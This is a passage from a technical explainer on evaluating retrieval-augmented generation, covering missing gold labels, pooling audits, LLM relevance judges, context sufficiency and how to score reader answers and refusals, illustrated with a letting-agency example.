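| A "hard negative" collected for the same question | 41% |
| A gold document for another turn of the conversation | 19% |
| A near-duplicate of a gold document | 14% |
| Another chunk of the gold page | 13% |

A hard negative is a passage that looks relevant to a question but is labeled "wrong". To make a test harder, benchmark builders collect these passages, often with software and without reading each one closely. One question in RECOR is why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. A hard negative for this question explains that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose, which is the answer. The gold document contains the same passage word for word.

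The agency's gold set could have gaps from all these sources. Its neighbouring chunks overlap, and its letters repeat each other. If it asks a model to find "confusing" chunks about notice and marks them all as wrong, some of them may contain the answer, 60 days.

### The example of MS MARCO

MS MARCO is a set of questions that people typed into Microsoft's Bing search engine, with 8.8 million passages to search. Its labels usually mark only one passage per question as correct. Kochergin and Konovalov report that studies from 2021 and 2022 found that such labels missed many relevant passages, and that this hurt embedding-based retrievers most.

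The TREC Deep Learning tests use the same passages with far more labels per question, but those labels are out of date too. Kochergin and Konovalov cite a 2025 experiment on the 2019 test that examined the unjudged passages in each reranker's top ten. Half of these passages were relevant in the results from MonoT5, a 2020 reranker, compared with 86% to 88% in those from newer rerankers that reason before they score. Using the 2019 labels without adding to them would penalise the newer rerankers for ranking relevant passages highly.

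### An audit that doubled the list

Before releasing the maternal-health benchmark, Ren measured how many relevant chunks its labels missed. The first pool took the top ten chunks from each of three retrievers, about 25 chunks per query. For a sample of 100 queries, the judge then labelled a wider pool made up of the top 20 from each of five retrievers. The first pool contained only 49% of the relevant chunks found in the two rounds combined, so the rest had been counted as irrelevant.

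Ren therefore labelled a larger pool for all 3,185 queries, using the top 20 chunks from each of six retrievers. This took 230,964 labels instead of 78,571. On the 100 audited queries, the five-retriever version of this pool contained about 99% of the known relevant chunks.

The 99% is weak evidence that the wider pool is complete, because the reference set was also built by pooling. The wider pool supplied nearly all of the chunks in that set, so it could hardly have scored much lower. Suppose the two rounds found 100 relevant chunks, 99 of them in the wider pool, and another 50 relevant chunks lay outside both pools. The audit would report 0.99, but the wider pool would contain only 99 ÷ 150 = 0.66 of the relevant chunks. For the same reason, the true completeness of the first pool may be below 0.49. Ren acknowledges that chunks outside every retriever's top 20 remain unjudged.

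Both figures also use the lenient cut-off, which accepts some chunks that are on the topic but don't contain an answer. The figures therefore don't show how many of the missing chunks contained one.

### Which metrics suffer most

Missing and wrong entries affect the metrics differently:

| Metric | Effect of a missing entry | Effect of a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Too low if the retriever returned the passage, often too high if it did not | Too high if returned, too low if not |
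| Precision | Too low if returned | Too high if returned |
| nDCG | Can go either way | Can go either way |
| Hit rate, reciprocal rank | Too low if the passage ranks above every listed one | Too high if it ranks above every real answer |

Ren considers recall the metric most sensitive to an incomplete pool, because its denominator is the number of relevant chunks, which will be wrong if some are missing. Precision also suffers, and nDCG is moderately sensitive. Ren recommends relying mainly on hit rate and reciprocal rank, because retrieving one listed chunk is enough for a hit, even if many others are missing from the list.

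That advice is sound when most questions have several listed chunks, because a good retriever will probably return at least one of them. It is less safe under strict scoring, where a question may have only one listed answer and a missing entry can turn a hit into a miss. A large relabelling project shows how often this can happen.

### Letting two judges argue

Ban and colleagues presented that project at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their method, DREAM, uses two copies of Llama-3.3-70B as judges. Both receive the question, its accepted answers and a chunk. One starts from the position that the chunk is relevant, the other that it is not. Each then criticises the other's argument, quotes evidence from the chunk and gives a new label. If they agree, the chunk gets that label. If they still disagree after two rounds, three crowd workers read the arguments and vote.

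Ban and colleagues tested this on 700 expert-labelled chunks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of relevant chunks labelled correctly and the share of irrelevant chunks labelled correctly.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| One judge working alone | 73.9% | None |
| Sending the least confident cases to people | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| DREAM | 95.2% | 3.5% |
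| Crowd workers only | 93.8% | 100% |

For the two methods that send some cases to people, the accuracy covers only the cases the models decided. The judge working alone accepted about half of the irrelevant chunks, and the debate cut this to 8.1%. The arguments also helped the crowd workers with the doubtful cases, where their balanced accuracy was 92.0% when they could read the debate and 87.3% when they could not.

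They then used DREAM to look for missing labels in seven public test sets, including MS MARCO and Natural Questions. They pooled the top ten results of 25 retrieval systems for 3,657 questions, removed obviously irrelevant chunks with a simpler filter, and labelled the remaining 116,622 question-chunk pairs. People had to decide 4,056 of them, at a cost of about $506. The original lists had 6,976 gold chunks, about two per question. DREAM added 29,824, bringing the average to about ten.

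If the error rates from the expert sample apply to the whole set, about a quarter of the new gold chunks don't support an answer. Even with that many removed, the original lists would have contained only about a quarter of the known answers. Unlike many of the gaps in Ren's audit, these matter for strict scoring, because a chunk had to support an accepted answer.

With the longer lists, 20 of the 25 systems changed rank, counting moves of a single place. Hit rates rose for every system, but by different amounts. The share of questions with a hit in the top ten rose from 0.42 to 0.65 for BM25 keyword search and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Arctic, a recent embedding model, so the gap between them shrank from 34 points to 22. Arctic gained less even though more of its top-ten results were unlisted answers (21%, against 15% for BM25), because it more often had a listed passage in the top ten already.

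The new labels also matched the reader's performance better. Ban and colleagues counted how often a hit came with a correct answer or a miss with a wrong one. This agreement rose from 70% to 84% on average, and from 59% to 88% on MS MARCO. Under the old labels, a correct answer after an apparent miss looked as if the reader had relied on its memory, when it had often read the answer in a passage missing from the gold set.

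### Audits that found few gaps

Some gold sets are more complete. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *MRMR*, a benchmark of expert questions with images, in fields from medicine to engineering, and had people check the top documents returned by the best multimodal retriever.

| Task | Documents checked | Missing labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding background knowledge | 120 | 3 | 0 |
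| Finding a theorem | 120 | 4 | 3 |

Two features of the collection explain the low counts. For the knowledge questions, experts checked web pages collected for each question and dropped those on which they and a model disagreed, which made up 30% to 60% of cases depending on the field. This removed many borderline documents. Most of the other documents came from a large general collection and were unlikely to help with a question about, for example, a microscope slide. A company's own files have several documents on every subject, so they will seldom divide as clearly into documents that help with a question and documents that don't.

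The share of gold documents missing from the list could be higher than the 2.5% of documents with missing labels. The knowledge questions have about two gold documents each, so if the 120 documents were the top ten for 12 questions, the lists for those questions would have about 23 entries. With three more documents that should have been listed, completeness would be about 23 ÷ 26 = 0.88. Any unlisted answers below the top ten would lower it further.

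*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that Claude checked 100 documents the experimenters had added to five collections as distractors, chosen only because they were not on the gold lists. Claude found none that were relevant and nine that were partly relevant. Documents chosen this way are much less likely to contain an answer than documents a good retriever ranks highly, so the result doesn't conflict with the higher rates found elsewhere.

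The paper gives a 95% interval of 0% to 0% for the share of missed answers, which is too narrow. The interval comes from the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed labels, so if every observed label is zero, every new sample is all zeros too. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%, which is still below the paper's threshold of 5%. But for each collection separately, with only 20 documents checked, the limit is 14%.

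### An audit for the letting agency

The agency can audit its list in four steps:

1. Inspect every apparent miss. For each question and retriever with no gold chunk in the top k, a person reads the top k and looks for an unlisted answer. The person does this for all the retrievers, because correcting the misses of only one would favour it.
2. Sample the unjudged candidates. These are the chunks that some retriever ranks fairly high, say in its top 50, but that nobody has labelled. A person labels a random sample of them.
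3. Verify the existing gold entries. For each one, a person copies out the words that answer the question, and removes the entry if there are none.
4. Re-score all the retrievers on their saved results with the corrected list, including any that the agency had rejected.

Inspecting the misses is an efficient way to find gaps in the gold set, because that is where gaps are most likely to be. The random sample is still needed to estimate how many answers remain missing, because the gaps found among the misses are not a random sample.

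Suppose the agency has 150 questions, 200 gold entries that have all passed the third step, and 5,000 unjudged candidates. A person labels 250 candidates and finds 5 answers, or 2%. At that rate, about 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 entries are missing. The 95% Wilson interval for the rate is 0.86% to 4.6%, or 43 to 230 missing entries.

| | Missing entries | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 100 | 200 ÷ 300 = 0.67 |
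| If few are missing | 43 | 200 ÷ 243 = 0.82 |
| If many are missing | 230 | 200 ÷ 430 = 0.47 |

The interval is wide because it is based on only five finds, and an exact method would widen it slightly, to between 33 and 230. It still rules out a nearly complete list. If 20 of the 200 entries had failed the check in the third step, the estimate would be even lower, at 180 ÷ 280 = 0.64.

Sampling estimates how many entries are missing but finds few of them. Adding the five passages it found to the list raises completeness only from 200 ÷ 300 to 205 ÷ 300. To find most of the other 95, a person or a program has to read the remaining 4,750 candidates.

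A language-model judge could do this cheaply, but answers are so rare among the candidates that a small false-alarm rate causes a large problem. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of real answers and only 2% of other chunks, which is better than most judges manage on related passages. Of the original 5,000 candidates, it would accept:

- 100 × 0.95 = 95 chunks with an answer
- 4,900 × 0.02 = 98 chunks without one

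About half of its finds would be false. If the agency added them all, the list would include nearly every answer, but a quarter of its 393 entries would be wrong. A person should therefore check each find before it goes on the list. They would read 193 chunks instead of 5,000, and the corrected list would have 295 of the 300 answers.

Before starting the audit, the agency can check whether missing labels could change its decision. It can compute each retriever's strict precision twice, first counting unjudged chunks as wrong and then counting them as correct. If one retriever's lower figure is above the other's higher figure, labeling the unjudged chunks could not reverse their order. If the ranges overlap, the audit is worth the effort. If a retriever has many more unjudged chunks in its top k than the others, the gold set may also be unfair to it.

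### Why labels inside the pool can't vouch for what lies outside

The estimate of 0.67 covers only the 200 gold entries and the 5,000 candidates. With 150 questions and, say, 2,000 chunks, there are 300,000 question-chunk pairs, and perhaps 290,000 of them are neither labelled nor among the candidates.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no amount of labelling inside a pool can guarantee anything about the answers outside it. They compare two imaginary collections whose pools have identical labels. In one collection, no chunk outside the pool contains an answer, and in the other, every chunk outside does. An auditor who sees only the labels inside the pool must report the same limit on the number of missing answers for both collections. For that limit to be reliable in both, it has to allow for the possibility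 that every chunk outside the pool contains an answer.

Ban and colleagues found few new gold chunks as they added the last of their 25 systems to the pool, and concluded that they had removed the major gaps. This suggests that another system of the same kind would find little. But it can't rule out missing gold chunks that all 25 systems rank below tenth place, perhaps because they all handle long chunks or unusual wording poorly.

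The only way to get a guarantee is to label a random sample from outside the pool. If the sample contains no answers, the standard calculation gives these limits at 95% confidence:

| Labels, with no answers found | Highest plausible share of answers outside the pool |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 598 | 0.5% |

Such a sample can be enough when relevant items are common. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. A person labels 300 of the rejected sentences and finds none relevant, so at most 853 relevant sentences were rejected. A second sample shows that the filter selected at least 4,983 relevant sentences. Its recall is therefore at least 4,983 ÷ (4,983 + 853) = 0.85. If one of the 300 sentences had been relevant, the upper limit of 853 would have risen to 1,287.

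For the agency, the same effort would guarantee a completeness of only about 0.06. If 300 random pairs from outside the pool contain no answers, the share of answers there is at most about 1%. But 1% of 290,000 pairs is about 2,900, so the list of 200 entries could be missing that many answers.

A useful guarantee would require a lot of labelling. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 50 answers lie outside the pool, the agency would have to label about 16,900 random pairs and find no answers among them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a limit on how far a better method can reduce this number. Any method that is right 95% of the time, and that gives the all-clear 95% of the time when nothing is missing, needs an average of at least 5,200 labels from outside the pool in that case. The number of labels needed is proportional to the size of the unlabelled region and inversely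 proportional to the number of missing answers the agency will tolerate.

The calculation also assumes that every label is right. A judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 340 of the 16,900 pairs by mistake, and a person would have to check each one. If the judge missed real answers, the guarantee would no longer hold as stated.

Most of those 290,000 pairs combine a question about notice with a chunk about something like laundry hours, so the agency may reasonably assume that few of them contain an answer, but the audit has not tested that assumption.

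The agency can still search outside the pool for missing answers. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a system's answer and the passages it retrieved. A model lists the topics these cover, writes questions about topics that seem to be missing, and searches again. A judge then keeps only documents that add new information. On four public test sets, this recovered 9% to 29% of the gold documents that BM25 had not ranked in its top 500, and 48% on TREC-COVID. The agency would have to drop the judge's filter, because a second chunk stating the 60 days adds no new information but still belongs on the list. Even if the search finds no missing answers, the list may be incomplete.

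If the agency widens its pool in response to an audit, it needs a new random sample to measure the wider pool's completeness, because the old labels helped to shape that pool. It should also state the limits of the figure it publishes. Its 250 labels can support the claim "completeness of 0.67 within the top 50 of our five retrievers, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.82".

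## Judging the whole retrieved set and scoring refusals

Even a complete and accurate gold list can't always show whether the letting agency's assistant should have answered a question. For the question about the building with the roof garden, one chunk places the garden at Elm House and another gives the notice period there. Both are labelled "related", so strict scoring records a miss. But a reader that receives both chunks can answer "90 days", so refusing would be a mistake.

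Labels on single chunks can also make a set look better than it is. If the tenant asks how much notice to give and how to deliver it, the term clause alone earns a strict hit, even though it answers only half of the question. If two current documents give different notice periods, each earns a hit, but a reader with both can't tell which is right. The agency therefore needs a label for the whole set to score refusals.

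An evaluation should label the text that reaches the reader model. This may be shorter than what the retriever returned, because many systems trim the chunks to fit a limit. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined questions from HotpotQA, whose answers combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. Even when the retriever had found every gold paragraph, trimming removed the answer for 27% of the questions.

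### When a set is sufficient

Researchers usually call the text given to the reader model its context. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if it supports at least one plausible answer. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks where somebody was born. A context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

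The definition lets a reader combine facts, but not assume a connection that the context doesn't state. If a context says only that Bob's mother was born in New York, it doesn't show where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Ambiguous questions need a context that separates the possible meanings. For the question "What sport does Mia play?", used by Joren and colleagues, a context is sufficient if it says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball, because it answers the question for either Mia. The context can also be ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille does. For the question "How much notice is required?", a set that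 gives separate periods for tenants, landlords and plumbers would be sufficient, while a chunk that says "60 days' notice is required" without specifying what the notice is for would be insufficient.

A live system can use this definition because applying it doesn't require a reference answer. But a context can be sufficient even when the answer it supports is wrong. If the assistant retrieves only the old letter with the 30-day period, that context counts as sufficient because it supports a plausible answer. An evaluator has a reference answer and should separately record whether the supported answer matches it.

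Judges also need a written rule for how much inference to allow. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, tested a method that accepted reasonable inferences on FaithEval, a benchmark that requires explicit statements. One question asks what teachers are at high risk for. The benchmark's builders had deleted a sentence about burnout and therefore labelled the passage insufficient, but the passage still listed occupational stress as a hazard, and the method accepted it. The method's accuracy on FaithEval rose from 58% to 90% when Jain and Garimella changed the prompt to require explicit matches. The agency's rule for single chunks, which allows arithmetic and everyday knowledge, can also apply to sets.

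Language models can assign these labels, with mixed accuracy. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 contexts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels (95% interval about 87% to 96%) without seeing a reference answer. Searching for the answer string matched 81%. Jain and Garimella ran the same kind of judge with GPT-4o, which was right on 84% of HotpotQA contexts but only 59% to 65% of those from MuSiQue, whose questions need up to four linked facts.

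Some judges are too strict. The one in *S2G-RAG* (2026) rejected 32% of sufficient HotpotQA contexts but accepted only 6% of insufficient ones. With such a judge, a reader that correctly combines two chunks would often appear to have answered without support.

### How readers respond to each kind of set

Joren and colleagues compared several readers on the human-labelled contexts. These are the shares of correct answers, refusals and wrong answers for three of them:

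| Reader | Sufficient: correct | Refused | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |

Better retrieval would not have prevented the wrong answers in the left half of the table. In the right half, the readers often answered when they should have refused.

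On larger benchmarks, where a model labeled each context as sufficient or insufficient, leading reader models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think the models had learned most of these answers in training. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or combined a fact from the context with one learned in training. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the context was sufficient.

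Adding context can also make a reader refuse less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The 10.2% covers all the questions, so the comparison exaggerates the effect if the questions with insufficient context were harder than average.

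Newer readers have not solved the problem. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) made questions unanswerable by deleting the gold articles from the search index, along with any retrieved passage that contained the answer string. On 257 such questions from Natural Questions, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 0.4% of the time. It answered 42% correctly from memory and gave a wrong or hedged answer to 53%, though scoring by string matching overstates the number of wrong answers.

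Instructing the reader to answer "unknown" when it had no supporting evidence raised refusals to 21%. Correct answers from memory fell from 42% to 22%, while wrong ones fell only from 53% to 51%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the system's purpose. A trivia assistant would lose correct answers and avoid few mistakes. The letting agency might prefer the refusals, because a notice period that the reader learned from other leases is right only by chance.

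### Building insufficient sets for a test

An evaluator testing a judge of sufficiency needs some contexts known to be insufficient. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) shows three ways to make them, using the question "When was Parasite's director born?" In the sufficient set, one passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director of *Parasite*, and the other gives Bong's birth year as 1969.

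| Method | Question | Passages | Cue that can give the label away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Unchanged | The director's name | The set is smaller |
| Substitution | Unchanged | The director's name, and an award the film won in 2019 | The new passage differs from the one it replaced |
| Question swap | Where was Parasite's director born? | The director's name and birth year | The question has different wording |

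A judge can use these cues to score well without checking whether the passages answer the question. Chen and colleagues measured the cues with pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a method scores the sufficient set above the insufficient one. Ties count as half, and chance accuracy is 0.5.

On IIRC, a benchmark whose sets vary in size, counting the passages scored 0.891. On HotpotQA, Chen and colleagues substituted passages and weighted the question's words by rarity. The removed passage typically contained 45% of that weight and its replacement 5%. A program that looked only for the passage with the least overlap with the question scored 0.941. On SQuAD 2.0, word overlap scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when people had written them about that passage.

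Adding the same 20 passages to both sides hid only some of the cues. It reduced the word-overlap score on HotpotQA from 0.941 to 0.510, but a classifier that saw only the passages still scored 0.743. If the agency removes the term clause to create a test, it should replace the clause with another chunk about notice. It should also check whether the number of chunks or their word overlap can predict the labels.

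Chen and colleagues identify three kinds of failure that a judge has to handle, which can overlap:

- **A missing part.** The passages support some of what the question needs but not all of it, like a set that names the director and gives no birth date.
- **The right topic without an answer.** The passages are about the subject, but nothing in them answers the question, like a set of chunks on how to deliver notice.
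- **Facts spread over several passages.** No passage is enough alone, so a judge that reads them one at a time can't tell a complete set from an incomplete one.

They also tested 12 readers, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, on 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient sets. They instructed the readers to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The readers still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the insufficient sets, and refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. Phi-4, the best reader on insufficient sets, also refused 18.3% of the sufficient ones, so to some extent it refused whether or not the documents contained the answer.

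### A cheap scorer, and what its lead means

Chen and colleagues' scorer, RINSE, runs before the reader model and adds up three measures, one for each kind of failure. The first measures how well the passages cover each short stretch of the question. The second uses a small question-answering model to find the most likely answer in any passage and compare it with the option of no answer. The third, for facts spread over several passages, takes a signal from the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reads up to five passages together.

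RINSE had an average pairwise accuracy of 0.837 across six datasets. GPT-6 Luna, asked directly with the prompt from Joren and colleagues, scored 0.784. RINSE took a median of 37 milliseconds per question on one GPU.

These two figures measure different abilities. GPT-6 Luna labelled each set yes or no, and 26% to 57% of pairs were ties because both sets got the same label. Exactly one label in each tie is right, so GPT-6 Luna's 0.784 is also the share of all its labels that were right. RINSE only had to rank the two sets in each pair. An evaluator normally has one set per question and has to choose a cut-off to turn RINSE's score into a label.

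RINSE was less impressive when Chen and colleagues used it with a cut-off to decide whether to call each of the 12 readers. On average, the readers answered 51.1% of the insufficient cases, down from 63.6%, but they also answered fewer of the sufficient cases, 78.3% instead of 86.1%. RINSE blocked about a fifth of the unsupported answers and a tenth of the supported ones.

Part of RINSE's lead may also come from how the pairs were made. On IIRC, RINSE scored 0.926 and GPT-6 Luna 0.813. When Chen and colleagues kept only pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE scored 0.773 and GPT-6 Luna 0.774. RINSE kept its lead on three other datasets in similar checks, each controlling for one cue.

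Chen and colleagues also tested RINSE and GPT-6 Luna on sets that real retrievers had returned, and RINSE scored 0.813 to GPT-6 Luna's 0.800. For this test, they labeled a set sufficient if it contained every gold passage. Some of these labels may be wrong, because a set that lacks a gold passage can still contain the answer in a passage not listed as gold.

### Treating "no gold" as "no answer"

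Kochergin and Konovalov's *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* measures how often such labels are wrong. They tested the common shortcut of labelling a context insufficient if it contains none of the question's gold passages. This requires no new labelling, but it depends on a gold list that may have many gaps.

Kochergin and Konovalov applied it to the same RECOR results in which they had found many unlisted answers. The results cover four retrievers and 858 conversation turns. phi-4 had labelled each set of five documents "yes", "partial" or "no" for whether it supported the core of the reference answer. The table covers only the sets without a gold document. We calculated the "partial" and "no" columns from the published results.

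| Retriever | nDCG@10 | Yes | Partial | No | Precision of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, latest question only | .18 | 28% | 11% | 61% | .68 |
| BM25 with the conversation so far | .44 | 45% | 19% | 36% | .44 |
| BM25 with model-expanded queries | .55 | 68% | 17% | 15% | .18 |
| The same plus embeddings | .59 | 72% | 20% | 8% | .10 |

For the strongest retriever, phi-4 found the answer in 72% of all the sets that the shortcut labeled insufficient, and judged only 8% to be clearly insufficient. Precision is the share of these sets that really are insufficient, leaving out the partial ones, so it is 8 ÷ (8 + 72) = .10.

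Suppose one of the agency's retrievers returns no gold chunk for 20 questions, but 14 of the retrieved sets contain the answer in an unlisted passage, such as the guidance letter. The reader answers those 14 questions correctly and refuses the other 6, as it should. Under the shortcut, the correct response to all 20 is a refusal, so this reader gets a refusal rate of 30%. A reader that refused all 20, including the 14 it could have answered, would get 100%.

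Precision falls partly because strong retrievers return few insufficient sets. Over all 858 turns, phi-4 labeled 386 of the weakest retriever's sets insufficient and only 42 of the strongest's. The shortcut also became less informative. The share of insufficient sets it caught minus the share of sufficient sets it wrongly flagged, which doesn't depend on how common insufficient sets are, fell from .52 to .15. By the published figures, about 30 of the strongest retriever's 42 insufficient sets contained a gold document, so the shortcut missed most of them.

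### Five checks on the judges

These results all depend on phi-4's judgments. If phi-4 marked any document on the right topic as containing the answer, strong retrievers would appear to return more answers just because they return more documents on the topic. Kochergin and Konovalov checked for this problem in five ways.

Counting nearly word-for-word copies of gold documents is a check that needs no judge. These copies were much more common in the no-gold sets of the two strongest retrievers than in those of the weakest. The count gives a lower limit on the number of unlisted answers, because copies account for only some of them.

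The shortcut's precision also fell with other labellers. With Qwen3-14B, a stricter judge, it fell from .84 to .21. With Claude Opus 5.5, which labelled 250 contexts without being told which retriever had returned them or whether they contained gold, it fell from .70 to .21. Four small open models showed the same decline but were much more lenient.

A negative control is a test in which the correct result is known to be "no". Kochergin and Konovalov paired each turn with documents retrieved for a different conversation in the same subject area, after removing any of the turn's own gold documents. A sound judge should almost never return "yes" for these pairs. Qwen3-14B never returned "yes" in 858 cases, while phi-4 did in 4.1% and the small models in 7% to 31%. Correcting for phi-4's error rate lowered the share of retrieved sets without gold documents that still contained an answer from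 28% to 25% for the weakest retriever and from 72% to 70% for the strongest.

This control can't rule out leniency towards documents about the same question, which are harder to tell from documents that contain the answer. The reader test is stronger evidence on that point. Qwen3-4B answered correctly far more often when phi-4 had found an answer in the documents than when phi-4 had found none. Without documents, Qwen3-4B refused almost every time and so got almost nothing right. This suggests that the documents prompted its answers, though it doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. A second model graded the answers and gave nearly the same figures.

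For the last check, Kochergin and Konovalov used human judgments from MTRAG, another benchmark, which records the passages that annotators read and rejected. Shown one passage at a time, phi-4 accepted 59% of the gold passages and 8% of the rejected ones. The rejected passages had come up in a search for the same question, so this check tests for the kind of leniency that the negative control misses.

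### How the shortcut changes conclusions

Kochergin and Konovalov listed 258 comparisons that a study of refusals might report, such as whether one reader refuses more than another. Replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 comparisons, including the direction of 13. Replacing phi-4 with Qwen3-14B changed the significance of 25 but the direction of none. Kochergin and Konovalov did not correct for multiple comparisons, so these counts give only a rough idea of the problem's scale.

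The shortcut also ranked the wrong detector of insufficient sets first. Detectors were compared by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random sufficient set above a random insufficient one. For BM25 with the conversation so far, the retriever's own top score reached .73 under the shortcut, ahead of .63 for the best reader's estimate of whether it could answer. Under phi-4's labels, the reader Qwen3-4B came first with .74. This makes sense because the shortcut records only whether the retriever found the gold document, and the retriever's confidence is a good guide to that.

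RECOR's list has many gaps, partly because its builders collected hard negatives that contained answers. MTRAG has no such negatives, so it is a fairer test of the shortcut. Its annotators held conversations with a live system, marked the relevant passages and could search for more. On 777 of its turns, the shortcut's precision still fell from .72 to .50 as nDCG@10 rose from .18 to .42. Among retrieved sets with no gold passage, the share that contained an answer rose from 23% to about 40%. For the retriever that used embeddings alone, about half of the unlisted answers came only from passages that no annotator had seen for that turn.

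The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is less certain. Language models supplied most of the labels, and people never checked most of the unlisted answers. All the judges saw the reference answer, so they may have seen it in documents that only came close to stating it. They also often disagreed about individual sets. The judges phi-4 and Qwen3-14B gave the same three-way label 70% of the time, with a kappa of .44, although kappa was .74 when both chose "yes" or "no". The agency could use such judges to compare averages, but it should not rely on one judge's label for a single set.

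One of the main claims depends on how "partial" sets are counted. If they count as sufficient, the shortcut flags 1.6 times as many insufficient sets as phi-4 for the weakest retriever and 3.8 times as many for the strongest. If they count as insufficient, the ratio stays between 1.07 and 1.30 and shows no trend. Either way, the shortcut's precision falls as the retriever gets stronger, from .72 to .28 when partial sets count as insufficient. The totals can be similar even when the shortcut flags the wrong sets, because its false alarms and misses partly cancel out.

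### Scoring answers and refusals

The agency can avoid the shortcut by labelling what each set supports:

1. Save the exact text that the reader received for each question, along with its response.
2. Split the question into the parts it names. For each part, have a judge write down the answer that the text supports and cite the chunks, before it sees the reference answer. Then compare the two.
3. Run a negative control on the judge, and have people label a sample of sets from each retriever. The sample should include sets without gold that the judge called sufficient.
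4. Mark the response to each part as correct, wrong or a refusal, without looking at the set's label.
5. Combine the two labels using the table below, and report every cell for each retriever.

| What the text supports | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Success | Reader's error | False refusal |
| No answer | Correct but unsupported | Unsupported error | Correct refusal |
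| Only a wrong answer | Correct but unsupported | Error from the documents | Safe refusal |

The last row covers sets like the one with only the outdated letter. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) creates such sets by replacing the answer in a gold passage with a plausible wrong one, and treats refusal as the only correct response. That standard is too strict for a reader of private documents, because nothing in the retrieved set shows that the lease now says 60 days. The agency should attribute these errors to the retriever or the collection, and count them separately from answers that no document supports. A set with two current documents that conflict belongs in the middle row, though a response that reports the conflict is better than a bare refusal.

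"Partial" sets can be handled by scoring each part of the question separately. If the text gives the notice period but not the method of delivery, the ideal response answers the first part and declines the second. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this with 30 cases, each with a three-part question and material covering some or all of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim for 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to use only the material and say what it did not cover reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. These results are much better than the 12 readers' scores above, but the cases were few and the material was short.

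The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. For example, one response gave 6.5 as the required test score, when the material said only that most programmes require it. Haiku found such additions in 2% of the covered parts of the answers it wrote with the added instruction, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17%. When Haiku judged the answers written without that instruction, it led Llama by 10 points on the share of parts handled correctly. The lead disappeared when Sonnet judged the same answers. The agency should therefore repeat the scoring with a second judge before it concludes that one reader is better.

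Some responses decline and then answer anyway, such as "The documents don't say, but it is usually 30 days." *MARO* (2026) labels these separately as hedges. Mohammadi counts them as claims, which is the safer rule here because the tenant may act on the 30 days. A standard faithfulness score can't replace these labels. Mohammadi tried the faithfulness score from RAGAS, a popular evaluation toolkit. The score measures the share of a response's statements that the context supports. It marked down all 20 responses tested, including five Mohammadi judged faultless, partly because it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

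Reporting only the share of correct answers would omit most of what the table records. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) compared three readers using the same retrieved passages for Natural Questions. A reader counted as following the right policy if it answered correctly when retrieval succeeded and refused when retrieval failed.

| Reader | Correct answers | Refused after failed retrieval | Refused after successful retrieval | Followed the policy |
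|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 26.7% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.7% | 29.0% | 2.4% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.6% | 43.9% | 6.1% | 45.1% |

The three readers gave almost the same number of correct answers but behaved very differently when retrieval failed. The last column is also a weak summary, because retrieval failed for 65.2% of the questions and a reader that refused every question would have followed the policy that often, more than any of the three did. The agency should look at false refusals and correct refusals side by side rather than merge them into one score.

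von Däniken and colleagues also used the gold list to decide whether retrieval had succeeded. Of the answers that the readers gave after a "failed" retrieval, 18% to 28% were correct. The readers may have remembered these answers or found them in unlisted passages, and the data can't show which. Labels based on what the text supports would separate the two.

A good retriever may produce too few insufficient sets for the agency to measure refusals. With only ten, each refusal changes the rate by ten percentage points. The agency can create more by removing the answer-bearing chunks from its index and rerunning the search, so that other chunks about notice take their place. It has to remove both the term clause and the guidance letter, then label the new sets, because an unlisted chunk that contains the answer may move up into the top ten.
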